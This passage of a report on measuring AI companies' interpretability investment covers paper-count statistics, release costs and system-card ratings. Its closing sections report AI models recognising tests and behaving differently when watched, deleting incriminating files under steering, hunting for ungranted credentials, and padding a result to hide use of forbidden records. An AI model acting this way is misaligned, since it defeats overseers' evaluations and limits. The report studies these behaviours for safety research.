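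### Correcting a classifier's mistakes

To select relevant papers from the list, Strauss and colleagues first kept those with at least one of 23 terms in the title or abstract, such as "interpretability", "transparency" or "safety", and then used a language model to check whether they were relevant. The keyword filter, like the title search described earlier, can miss interpretability papers.

Two rates describe how well a classifier works. *Precision* is the share of the papers it flags that really belong, and *recall* is the share of the papers that really belong that it flags. If both are known, an analyst can correct the total:

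true count = flagged papers × precision ÷ recall

Multiplying by precision removes the papers the classifier wrongly flagged, and dividing by recall adds back the ones it missed. The next table applies the formula to Fir, an invented company.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers the classifier flagged | 40 | 50 |
| Precision | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Recall | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Estimated true count** | **60** | **50** |

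The classifier found 25 percent more papers in 2025, but Fir published about 17 percent fewer. The classifier had become better at finding them, perhaps because more authors had started using the word "interpretability" in their abstracts. Error rates distort a trend only if they change from year to year, so the analyst has to measure precision and recall separately for each year, and also for each company when comparing companies.

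An analyst can easily estimate precision by reading a sample of the flagged papers. Delaney and colleagues had people review the categories that a language model proposed, which improves precision but can't recover a paper that the search never found. To estimate recall, an analyst needs a list of relevant papers from another source, such as a search for the names of a company's researchers, and can then check what share of those papers the classifier flagged.

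Cottier and colleagues checked their dataset against 128 machine-learning papers from a separate database of notable AI systems. It contained 125 of them, a recall of 98 percent. They warn that the true figure is probably lower, since both databases favour famous papers. The Google DeepMind employee who thought that Delaney and colleagues had missed about half of his company's interpretability output was implying a recall of about 50 percent. If he was right, the company's count should be about twice as high.

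A short list of known papers gives a rough estimate of recall. If the classifier flags 12 of 20, the estimated recall is 0.6, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 0.81. Fir's true count for 2024 could then be anywhere from about 45 to 100, a range too wide to show whether its output fell in 2025.

Published accuracy figures can't always be used directly in the formula. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* describes how the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, built a classifier for AI safety papers. Its staff wrote simple labelling rules, kept those with a precision of at least 74 percent, and trained the classifier on the labels they produced. The 74 percent is a minimum for the individual rules, and the finished classifier's precision could be higher or lower.

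Some of the candidate rules in ETO's method used a paper's publication year as a clue. A classifier trained with such a rule might learn to flag recent papers more readily, and part of the count's rise over time would then come from the classifier itself.

For a single company's interpretability papers, reading the abstracts is better than correcting the count with a formula, since two people can read a few dozen in a day. The formula is useful for counts like the conference one, which covers 55,794 papers, too many to read.

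### Long studies and short notes

Fractional authorship still gives every paper a total weight of one, so a 100-page study by 25 people counts the same as a four-page note by one person, although the study may have taken a hundred times as much work.

A hypothetical company, Ginkgo, publishes one long study in 2024. Twenty-five people spent an average of six months each on it. In 2025 it publishes five short notes, each by two people who worked on it for two weeks.

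| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1 | 5 | +400% |
| Authors, added up over all papers | 25 | 10 | −60% |
| Months of work | 150 | 5 | −97% |

Adding up the authors correctly shows a fall here but greatly understates its size. For real companies, we can see only the first two rows. Weighting by authors also handles shared papers, if we count only the company's own people. The study by Kantamneni and colleagues would then add two to Google DeepMind's total, and the sparse-circuits paper would add six to OpenAI's if all its authors worked there.

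Weighting by author inherits the problems of author lists, which can include honorary authors and guests who helped for a week. A team that starts naming everyone who commented on a draft will appear to grow. Page counts are worse, because appendices are easy to add and an interactive article has no pages. The author-weighted total therefore serves as a check on the plain count. A second check is to leave out short notes. When all three counts move in the same direction, the choice of weights hardly matters.

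### Testing a yearly change for chance

Even a steady team publishes more in some years than in others. The exact binomial test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

Anthropic had 11 safety papers on the Future of Life Institute's list in 2024 and 20 in 2025. If the company's underlying rate had not changed, each of these 31 papers would have been equally likely to come out in either year, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of getting 11 or fewer heads in 31 tosses is about 7.5 percent. Doubling this to include equally lopsided splits in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of 0.15. A company with a constant rate would show a change at least this large about one time in seven, so the rise could easily be chance.

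OpenAI's rise from 2 papers in 2023 to 12 in 2024 is harder to attribute to chance, with a p-value of about 0.01. The table shows the results of the same test for several other changes, including changes in Anthropic's interpretability counts from the previous section.

| | First year | Second year | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety, 2023 and 2024 | 2 | 12 | 0.01 |
| Anthropic, safety, 2024 and 2025 | 11 | 20 | 0.15 |
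| Anthropic, safety, 2023 and 2025 | 7 | 20 | 0.02 |
| Google DeepMind, safety, 2023 and 2025 | 13 | 9 | 0.52 |
| Meta, safety, 2024 and 2025 | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Anthropic, interpretability (narrow), 2024 and 2025 | 4 | 9 | 0.27 |
| Anthropic, interpretability (middle), 2024 and 2025 | 5 | 14 | 0.06 |

A small p-value shows only that the number of listed papers changed by more than chance would usually explain. The cause could be more research, a new publishing policy or a more thorough compiler. OpenAI's 2024 increase, the clearest in the table, coincided with the Superalignment departures.

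Testing many changes also makes it more likely that one will seem significant by chance. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have eight yearly changes between them from 2023 to 2025, two each. The simplest correction is to multiply each p-value by eight, which raises the one for OpenAI's 2024 jump to about 0.10. This correction is severe, but an analyst who noticed the jump by scanning the table needs it, unless they already had a reason to ask about OpenAI in 2024.

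A large p-value doesn't show that nothing changed. Anthropic would have had to go from 11 papers to 24 for the p-value to drop below the usual threshold of 0.05. A team that published four papers in the first year would need at least 13 in the second. Cuts are even harder to detect. If a company closed its whole team and went from five interpretability papers one year to none the next, the p-value would be 0.06, which is not significant.

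Pooling several years gives much better evidence of an increase than comparing 2025 with 2024 alone. Anthropic's narrow interpretability count was 3, 3 and 4 from 2022 to 2024, then 9 in 2025. If the rate had been constant, each of those 19 papers would have had a one-in-four chance of appearing in 2025, and the probability of a result as unusual as 9 would be about 0.03. For the middle count (3, 4 and 5, then 14), it would be about 0.002.

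Both figures are somewhat too small because the test treats Anthropic's papers as independent, which they are not. Four of the nine narrow items appeared within two weeks of each other, and some came from the same line of research. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise in the middle count, and fairly unlikely to explain the rise in the narrow count.

### Five months of 2026

Scaling the 2026 figures up to a full year, as in the previous section, also multiplies the chance variation. Anthropic's eight safety papers in five months are compatible with an underlying rate of about 8 to 38 a year.

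It is better to leave the counts as they are and change the odds in the test. All of 2025 and the first five months of 2026 make 17 months, so at a constant rate each paper would have a 5 in 17 chance of falling in 2026. That rate would put about 8 of Anthropic's 28 papers in 2026, and it published 8 in those five months.

Google DeepMind had 9 papers in 2025 and 7 in the first five months of 2026. If its publication rate hadn't changed, we would expect about 5 of those 16 papers in 2026, and the p-value for 7 is 0.27. The apparent recovery may be real, but two papers more than expected aren't enough to tell.

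This test assumes that papers come out evenly over the year, which conference deadlines make unlikely. Comparing the same months in both years avoids the problem, as long as the list gives exact dates. Similarly, the conference count for 2026 includes ICLR and ICML but not NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year, so a fair comparison would leave NeurIPS out of the 2025 count as well.

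## Valuing released tools, dictionaries and models

Google DeepMind used over 20 percent as much computing power to train one set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as OpenAI used to train its 2020 large language model, GPT-3. A paper count would record that work as a single paper. Companies also release software that takes months of staff time, so a list of releases can reveal spending that paper counts miss. Releases are hard to value, however, because they range from a web demonstration to thousands of trained dictionaries.

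### What developers have released

OpenAI made the earliest release in the table below. In 2023 it published a language model's explanations of neurons in GPT-2, an older model. It released its first SAEs in 2024, and Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools from many organisations, lists the ones for GPT-2 Small. In late 2025 OpenAI released the models from its sparse-circuits research. OpenAI's page for one of them, *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, lists its size as 0.4 billion parameters and links to the others.

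Google DeepMind's releases are much larger. *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) announced Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, on 31 July 2024. Gemma 2 is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters. The company introduced a successor for Gemma 3 on 19 December 2025. Google DeepMind said in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) that, to its knowledge, this was the largest open-source release of interpretability tools by an AI lab.

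The second version relies more on transcoders. A transcoder learns to reproduce the calculation that one part of a model performs, whereas an SAE reproduces the model's activity. Researchers can use transcoders to trace how one feature leads to another.

Anthropic has released tools that work on other companies' models. Its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a library that graphs some of the internal steps behind a model's output. With *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it published code and trained versions of its method for translating a model's internal activity into text. Neuronpedia hosts the Jacobian Lens, a tool from the "global workspace" research that Anthropic features on its interpretability page.

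Alibaba's Qwen team also released a set of SAEs for seven of its models in April 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes them. Meta's record is thinner. It has a page for its LM Transparency Tool, an interactive program for analysing language models, and Neuronpedia reports that Anthropic's circuit-tracing library now supports transcoders that Zhao and colleagues trained at Meta.

| Date | Developer | Release | Models covered | Scale | Licence | Later support |
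|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | Neuron explanations | GPT-2 | — | — | — |
| 2024 | OpenAI | SAEs | GPT-2 Small | — | — | On Neuronpedia in 2026 |
| 2024 | Meta | LM Transparency Tool | Transformer language models | Software | — | — |
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B and 27B) | Over 2,000 SAEs | CC-BY-4.0 | Still available in 2026 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Circuit-tracing library | Open-weight models, at first Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | Software | Open source | New features since release |
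| Late 2025 | OpenAI | Sparse-circuit models | OpenAI's own research models | 0.4 billion parameters in one model | Apache 2.0 | — |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | Over 1 trillion parameters trained | CC-BY-4.0 | Current version |
| By 2026 | Meta | Transcoders | — | — | — | Works with the circuit-tracing library |
| April 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 544 SAEs | Custom Qwen licence | Too recent to judge |
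| May 2026 | Anthropic | Natural language autoencoders | Several open-weight models | Code and trained models | — | Too recent to judge |

Dashes mark unconfirmed details. The table isn't exhaustive, and companies missing from it, such as Microsoft and xAI, may have released something.

The licence affects how freely outsiders can use a release but hardly affects what it cost to make, since a company could switch licences with little work. Google DeepMind released its SAEs under CC-BY-4.0, which lets anyone reuse them with credit, although the Gemma 2 models have a separate custom licence. A Qwen model card also lists a custom licence for Qwen-Scope.

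Continued support is slightly better evidence of spending, if somebody is still working on the tool. Google keeps the original Gemma Scope available, which requires little more than storage, and directs users to the second version in its documentation, *Gemma Scope*. The circuit-tracing library has changed more. Version 0.2.0 used memory more efficiently and supported transcoders that span several layers, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*. The library's package page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, now offers half a dozen worked demonstrations. Neuronpedia credits the later addition of Meta's transcoders to Michael Hanna, who co-wrote the library as an Anthropic Fellow. It is unclear who paid for that work, so the updates are weak evidence that Anthropic is still funding the library.

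### Why the number of dictionaries is a poor unit

Qwen-Scope is one release, but it contains 544 SAEs in 14 groups, covering seven models. The Qwen team trained one SAE for each layer of each model, in two versions. The models have 272 layers in total, so the decision to cover every layer produced hundreds of dictionaries. If the team had covered only the middle layer of each model, it would have released 14 SAEs after doing most of the same engineering.

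The count for Gemma Scope also depends on the counting rule. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 400 SAEs in the main release, and over 2,000 when it includes several versions of each SAE that differ in how many features are active at once. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists 20 SAEs and transcoders for every layer. The five Gemma 3 sizes have 188 layers between them, and each model also has a chat version, so the release contains more than 7,500 dictionaries. But the team made the dictionaries for the chat versions by briefly training the existing ones further, which takes much less compute than starting again.

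Individual dictionaries also vary widely in how much compute they take to train. The smallest SAEs in the first Gemma Scope have about 16,000 features and were trained on 4 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. The largest have about a million features and were trained on 16 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to both the number of features and the number of tokens, so for the same place in the same model, the largest SAE took about 256 times as much compute as the smallest.

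Some dictionaries are even cheaper. *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*, a page for an SAE on one layer of Alibaba's model, reports using about 50 million training tokens, one-eightieth of the smallest amount used in Gemma Scope. Running the Qwen model on that much text and training the SAE would cost less than $10 at the prices assumed below.

Counting features instead of dictionaries doesn't solve the problem. Gemma Scope has more than 30 million features, but Lieberum and colleagues expect many to overlap. A larger SAE can also split one broad feature into several specialised ones, which raises the total without necessarily covering more of what the model represents. Parameter counts are no more reliable for comparing different kinds of release. OpenAI's sparse model has far fewer parameters than Gemma Scope 2, which has a trillion, but Gao and colleagues describe models of its kind as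 extremely expensive to train.

A count of dictionaries leaves out software. Anthropic's circuit-tracing library would score zero, although it lets other researchers do work that a folder of SAEs would not. Two Anthropic Fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, built it with two Anthropic mentors. If each Fellow spent four months on it and each mentor spent a tenth of that time, it took about nine person-months. The real figure could easily be half or twice that.

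### What Gemma Scope probably cost

It is better to estimate the computing power and person-months that went into a release. Gemma Scope is a good test case, because Lieberum and colleagues published unusually detailed training figures. They didn't publish a total cost, so the estimate below also needs several assumptions.

The usual estimate is that training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Google DeepMind used over 20 percent of that, so at least 6.3 × 10²² operations.

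The next step is to convert operations into chip time. The team trained most of its SAEs on TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI hardware, and reached 50.8 percent of the chips' maximum speed in the example it reports. Assuming a maximum of 123 trillion operations per second, each chip managed about 62.5 trillion:

6.3 × 10²² operations ÷ 62.5 trillion per second ≈ 1 billion seconds ≈ 280,000 chip-hours

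At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the training cost about $560,000. This estimate assumes every run used TPUv3 chips at that efficiency, although the team trained some of the largest SAEs on newer hardware.

The same figures give the cost of training a single dictionary. Eight chips took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 tokens for an SAE with about 131,000 features. Training it on 8 billion tokens therefore took about a day, or 195 chip-hours, which comes to $390.

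The 20 percent figure can be checked against the paper's list of SAEs. Training an SAE takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. At that rate, training one version of every SAE on the list takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations, and training five versions of each takes 5.9 × 10²², which is close to the published figure. Running the Gemma models to record their activity would add about 1 percent. The 20 percent therefore probably covers the SAEs that the team released, with little or nothing for experiments and failed runs. The table below assumes that this work took no computing power in the low case, as much as the final training in the middle case, and three times as much as the final training in the high case.

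Staff time is harder to estimate. The paper lists ten authors and their contributions. Seven wrote code, trained SAEs or ran evaluations, and the other three mainly led, advised or coordinated. It gives no dates for the work, but Google released the two larger Gemma 2 models in June 2024 and Gemma Scope at the end of July. The team presumably had the models earlier, so three months each for the hands-on authors is a reasonable middle guess. The table assumes a person-month costs $50,000, including pay, benefits and overheads.

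| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training (chip-hours) | 280,000 | 280,000 | 280,000 |
| Experiments and failed runs (chip-hours) | 0 | 280,000 | 840,000 |
| Computing cost | $0.56 million | $1.12 million | $2.24 million |
| Months for each of seven hands-on authors | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Months for each of three leaders | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Total person-months | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Staff cost | $0.6 million | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
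| **Total** | **$1.2 million** | **$2.3 million** | **$4.6 million** |

Only the first row comes fairly directly from published figures. The total excludes earlier research on the SAE design, contributions from people outside the author list, and Neuronpedia's work on the interactive demonstration. The middle estimate of 24 person-months is still useful for comparison with the headcounts earlier in this report, because it equals two full-time people for a year.

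The total also excludes storage, because its price is too uncertain. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of recorded activity, or roughly 22.5 million gigabytes. At a public cloud price of about $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing it would cost $450,000 a month, so two months of storage would cost almost as much as the computing in the middle case. But Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing the recordings for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. That is plausible only if Google pays far less than the public price, so storage probably cost it little.

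### Comparing Gemma Scope with later releases

Estimating the training compute of the Qwen team's SAEs gives a very different picture from counting them. Alibaba Cloud reports that the team trained them on 0.5 billion tokens, an eighth of the smallest amount used in Gemma Scope. Assuming one pass through that text, the six-operations rule gives about 7.6 × 10²⁰ operations for all 544 SAEs.

| | Gemma Scope | Qwen-Scope | Qwen-Scope as a share of Gemma Scope |
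|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries | Over 2,000 | 544 | About a quarter |
| Operations for final training | 6.3 × 10²² | 7.6 × 10²⁰ | About 1.2% |
| Cost of final training at $2 per chip-hour | $560,000 | $7,000 | About 1.2% |

This doesn't show that Alibaba invested 1 percent as much as Google DeepMind. Staff time must have been nearly all of Qwen-Scope's cost, since a month of one researcher's time costs several times more than the computing power for the final training. Most of the Qwen team's report is about applications. In one example, a model answering in English slipped into Chinese, and the researchers stopped it by suppressing a Chinese-language feature. They also used features to find overlapping test questions, write safety training data and discourage endless repetition. If eight people spent three months on the project, it took 24 person-months, the same as the middle estimate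 for Gemma Scope.

Gemma Scope 2 probably took more computing power than the first version, but McDougall and colleagues don't report a figure that would allow the same calculation. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data for it, roughly five times as much as for the first version. If the computing power used for training grew in proportion to storage, it was about as much as GPT-3 took, but this is a rough guess.

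The engineering was also harder. Some of the new dictionaries cover several layers at once, and the compute needed to train one naively grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues made it grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers by adapting specialised code from Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the sparse-circuits paper. They also started the multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones they had already trained. The technical paper has six authors, compared with ten for the first version. This doesn't necessarily mean investment was cut, because the team reused much of the earlier training method and may have needed fewer people.

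Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 about nine months after its team lowered the priority of basic SAE research. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team restates that decision and says it still hopes the tools will be useful to others. The technical paper is dated September 2025, three months before the public release. The release is good evidence that Google DeepMind made a large investment at some point before the end of 2025, but not that it was putting more people on SAEs by then, because release dates, like publication dates, can lag behind changes in staffing.

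### Releases by outsiders

Some of the best-known dictionaries for Meta's Llama models come from outside Meta. The OpenMOSS group at Fudan University made Llama Scope, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, made an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B. In January 2025 Goodfire released SAEs for that model and for Llama 3.3 70B (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*).

Other organisations' interpretability work on Llama models doesn't show that Meta spent anything on interpretability. Meta paid to train the models and chose to publish them, but it would probably have done both even if nobody had used them for interpretability research. Someone who searched for "Llama" and "sparse autoencoder" and credited the results to Meta would mistake other organisations' growing investment for Meta's. Meta should get credit only for work that its own staff did or that it funded, such as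 the transcoders by Zhao and colleagues.

This report's definition of interpretability investment doesn't include publishing a model's weights. If it did, every open-weight developer would get credit whenever someone else trained an SAE on one of its models. Publishing weights does help the field, and Meta deserves credit for that in a wider assessment of openness.

Developers can build interpretability tools for other companies' models. Anthropic built its circuit-tracing library for open-weight models such as Gemma and Llama. A commenter on instagraham's 2026 Hacker News post, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, listed the models covered by Anthropic's later release as Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. If the list is right, sorting releases by model name would credit Alibaba, Google and Meta with Anthropic's work.

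Credit for joint projects should be divided by who built each part. Anthropic acknowledges that the circuit-tracing graphs for Gemma use transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built the interactive website. Google DeepMind should get credit for the transcoders once, in 2024, and crediting Anthropic with them as well would count them twice. Anthropic should get credit for the library, and Decode Research for the website unless Anthropic paid for it.

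Outsiders can also add to a developer's release. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Our New Anthropic Collaboration, Contribution Opportunities, and More SAEs*, invite readers to train their own natural language autoencoders and submit them to Neuronpedia. If readers submit dozens, Anthropic's method will appear to be expanding even if the company has stopped working on it, so the analyst needs to record who trained each one.

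### Why closed models leave fewer releases

Anthropic found 30 million or more features in Claude 3 Sonnet, about as many as Google DeepMind reports for all of Gemma Scope. But a count of public dictionaries would credit Google DeepMind with more than 2,000 for Gemma Scope and Anthropic with none for Claude 3 Sonnet.

A dictionary is of little use without a way to observe the internal activity of the model it belongs to. Anyone can run an open-weight model and record that activity. Claude's users see only the text it writes, so they couldn't do much with Anthropic's dictionary unless the company also shared the model or gave them access to its internals. The dictionary alone would still reveal something about how Claude represents concepts, which a competitor could find useful.

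Release counts are an especially poor measure of investment in natural language autoencoders. Each autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model it explains. One copy turns the model's internal activity into text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that text. Releasing the pair for Claude would therefore mean releasing two slightly altered versions of Claude. Anthropic instead published trained autoencoders for open models and kept those for its own models private. Training them required reinforcement learning on two copies of a model, which Anthropic describes as expensive, and a list of downloads shows none of that spending.

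OpenAI's large SAEs have the same problem as Anthropic's. Lieberum and colleagues note that both companies trained them on proprietary models, which made the work harder for others to build on. OpenAI's public SAEs are for GPT-2 Small, a far weaker model than the ones it sells. Google DeepMind has an advantage because its researchers can publish what they train on Gemma, an open-weight model. Any dictionaries they train on Gemini, Google's closed model, are as hidden as Anthropic's.

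The bias is strong but not absolute, because closed-model companies can still release some work. Anthropic has released code and worked on other developers' models, and OpenAI has trained and released small research models. These releases give only a lower bound on what the companies spent, whereas Gemma Scope probably accounts for a good part of Google DeepMind's spending on SAEs in 2024.

Listing the dictionaries that companies describe in papers, as well as those they release, can correct part of the bias. If a paper gives the number of features, the number of tokens and the size of the model's internal state, the six-operations rule works whether or not the dictionary is public. The correction fails when a company leaves out those figures or never mentions the dictionary.

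### How much people use the tools

The available figures on use are poor. OpenAI's page for its sparse model gives downloads for only one month (1,309). The landing page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* shows no downloads because it contains no model files and the hosting site doesn't track downloads there. The files are in separate collections, so an analyst would have to add up the numbers for each one. Download counts can also exceed the number of users, since one researcher whose program fetches the model each time it runs can account for hundreds.

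Research that uses the tools is more informative. Google DeepMind says that its own and outside researchers have used the first Gemma Scope to study false statements by models, secrets that a model has learned but doesn't reveal, and ways to train safer models. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares parts of ordinary models with SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Citations are easier to count, but some come from papers that only mention a tool. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), for instance, cites the Gemma Scope 2 technical paper, but the citation alone doesn't show that the researchers ran any Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries.

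Convenience has a large effect on use. Researchers comparing Gemma Scope and Llama Scope loaded the SAEs with SAELens, a software library from outside Google. The version of SAELens they used couldn't load Gemma Scope's transcoders, so they had to choose the files by hand. They also knew of no public transcoders for Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3.1 8B. A few days' work on SAELens might have increased use of Gemma Scope's transcoders without Google DeepMind spending anything more.

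A tool's use also depends on how popular the underlying model is and how long the tool has been available. Gemma Scope will probably keep being cited after 2026, but Google DeepMind had spent the money on it by mid-2024. Counting each year's citations as that year's investment would make Google DeepMind's effort appear to grow long after the team had finished the work. A tool that Anthropic's researchers use every day on Claude has no public downloads, even if it cost more than everything in the table.

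## Reading system cards for interpretability in use

System cards reveal some of the private work that download figures miss. A developer publishes a card when it launches a model, so an interpretability test in the card means researchers had access to the model before the public and finished the test in time for the launch. Researchers writing a paper can choose an older or smaller model and take as long as they like. Paper counts also tend to leave this work out, because lists like the Future of Life Institute's exclude system cards.

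Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows signs of interpretability work done to a deadline. For one set of experiments, the interpretability researchers used only 50 prompts from Anthropic's automated behaviour tests and a slightly earlier version of the test setup, without the main tests' filter for unrealistic scenarios. They were apparently working while other staff were still improving the tests. This suggests that interpretability had become part of preparing a product, but it gives little idea of how many people were involved.

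### Five levels of use

Cards vary so much in length and style that it helps to give each one a level from 0 to 4, based on its strongest passage. The scale uses the middle definition of interpretability, so probes and steering count as well as reverse-engineering.

| Level | Name | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No mention | The card has nothing about examining a model's internals |
| 1 | Research or plan | The card mentions such work but doesn't apply it to the new model |
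| 2 | Exploration | Researchers examined the new model's internals, but the card lacks a method or a result |
| 3 | Reported test | The card has the method and result of a test on the new model's internals |
| 4 | Consequence | A result led to a change in training, safeguards or the release decision, or a safeguard itself reads the model's internals |

A card with only benchmark scores and refusal rates gets a 0. One passage in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gets a 1 because OpenAI stresses the importance of developing ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought. This score is slightly generous, since studying the model's internals is the obvious alternative but OpenAI doesn't name interpretability there.

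The summary of the Claude Mythos 5 card contains an example of level 2. Anthropic reports there that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive, but it does not describe the method. A fuller account later in the card would raise the level, so a code based on a summary is only a minimum.

Level 4 differs from level 3 in requiring that the interpretability result led to some action or decision. Cards report many changes that have nothing to do with interpretability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 explains that the company chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks because of the model's capabilities. This change to the safeguards doesn't earn a 4, since Anthropic doesn't connect it to an interpretability finding.

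The levels are ranks, so it makes no sense to average them or treat a 4 as twice a 2. They also measure how interpretability work is used, not how much effort it took. One person's probe can get a 4 if the company puts it in a product, while a long investigation by a whole team gets a 3 if nobody acts on it.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the most thorough level 3 case. It describes the first time Anthropic used mechanistic interpretability tools in its pre-release evaluations, and Anthropic believed this was the first pre-release white-box audit of any frontier language model. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the model behaved well in alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. If so, its scores would be a poor guide to how it behaves with real users.

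The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a model snapshot taken during post-training. After checking that it also worked on other snapshots, they compared the features active in an early snapshot with those active in the final model. Several of the features whose activity increased most on the alignment tests related to fake or fictional content. One responded to false statements and invented terms, and another to text that looked machine-generated.

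One of these features is number 1,016,802. If Anthropic numbers its features in order, the dictionary has more than a million features, about as many as the largest dictionaries in Gemma Scope. A count of public releases would not include this dictionary.

Growth in a feature doesn't show that the feature affects behaviour, so the researchers next suppressed it to see whether behaviour changed. They tested 14 directions in the model's activity. Ten were SAE features, and the other four came from pairs of opposite prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. Subtracting the model's activity on one prompt from its activity on the other gives a direction that roughly represents the difference between them.

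The next table shows the results on three sets of scenarios in which the model could do something harmful, such as deleting evidence.

| | Honeypots (100 prompts) | Research sabotage (50 prompts) | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was being tested | Over 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Harmful actions by Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful actions with one direction suppressed | Up to 8–9% | Up to a few percent | 0% |
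| Harmful actions by the older Sonnet 4 | About 11% | Over 40% | — |

The 8 percent rate mentioned earlier was the largest effect on one set of tests. On that set, most of the 14 directions produced harmful actions at a rate between 1 and 5 percent, or not at all. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features at the same strength produced none. This control matters because any strong enough disturbance might make a model behave badly.

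In one scenario, the model worked for a company and had been sharing its techniques with students. A compliance scan was coming, and a maintenance window would let the model delete the incriminating files without leaving a record. The unaltered model refused to delete them and didn't mention being tested. With one of the directions suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This suggests that the model can represent a scenario as a test without writing that it is one, and a monitor that reads only the model's reasoning would miss this.

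The evidence is weaker for the model's ordinary behaviour, without any suppression. In 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot, the activity of the four main features predicted which responses would be harmful only slightly better than chance. The researchers also chose how strongly to suppress the directions by trial and error, and they couldn't rule out that some directions mixed the idea of being tested with ideas about good behaviour, in which case suppressing them would have weakened both.

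Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models, but not all of it. Even with directions suppressed, the final model did no worse than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. The company called for more realistic tests and recommended making white-box audits a standard part of pre-release safety testing. But it didn't report changing the model's training or safeguards because of the audit, and it chose the release's safety standard based on automated tests of dangerous abilities. The card therefore stays at level 3.

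The audit also included a method that wouldn't count as interpretability here. Logit diff amplification exaggerates the differences between two models, using the scores each one gives to possible next words:

amplified scores = new model's scores + α × (new model's scores − old model's scores)

When the researchers compared Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4 and set α to 1, the amplified model wrote more often that it was being tested, and often did so earlier in its response. The result supports the rest of the audit, but the method needs only the models' output scores. The result appears in a section titled "White-box interpretability investigations", so a coder has to check the method rather than rely on the heading.

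### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview during training

By April 2026, Anthropic was also using interpretability during model training. Its card for Claude Mythos Preview says researchers periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and measured SAE features related to deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks. They flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activity was in the top 1 percent of a comparison set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the researchers removed the groups where the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

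Anthropic reports that it sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring revealed, which puts the card at level 4. It never trained the model directly on the features' activity. The rating depends on a single clause, however, because Anthropic doesn't say what problems it fixed or how many there were.

In one transcript flagged by the monitoring, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. While it was considering this, a feature that Anthropic had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The solution was valid, but rewarding it could have taught the model to ignore restrictions even when its internal activity represented doing so as wrong. That lesson might have carried over to other tasks.

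The card also reports experiments on destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. The researchers cut off real transcripts just before the destructive step and let the model continue while they amplified different directions. Directions for calm emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Directions for frustration, paranoia or careful thinking had the opposite effect.

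The experiments also showed that suppressing or amplifying a feature linked to bad behaviour can each reduce that behaviour. In one case the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given. Suppressing a feature for unsafe code made the model stop searching and try ordinary methods. Amplifying the same feature also reduced the searching, because the model more often refused to continue.

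It isn't always clear how much examining the model's internals added to reading the transcript. In another transcript, the model had instructions not to look at certain database records. It ran a search that was too broad, saw the answer to its task, and submitted it. It also widened the margin of error, reasoning in writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anyone reading that text would have suspected a cover-up. The features were most useful for showing that the search was probably an accident, since none of the worrying ones were active when the model wrote it.

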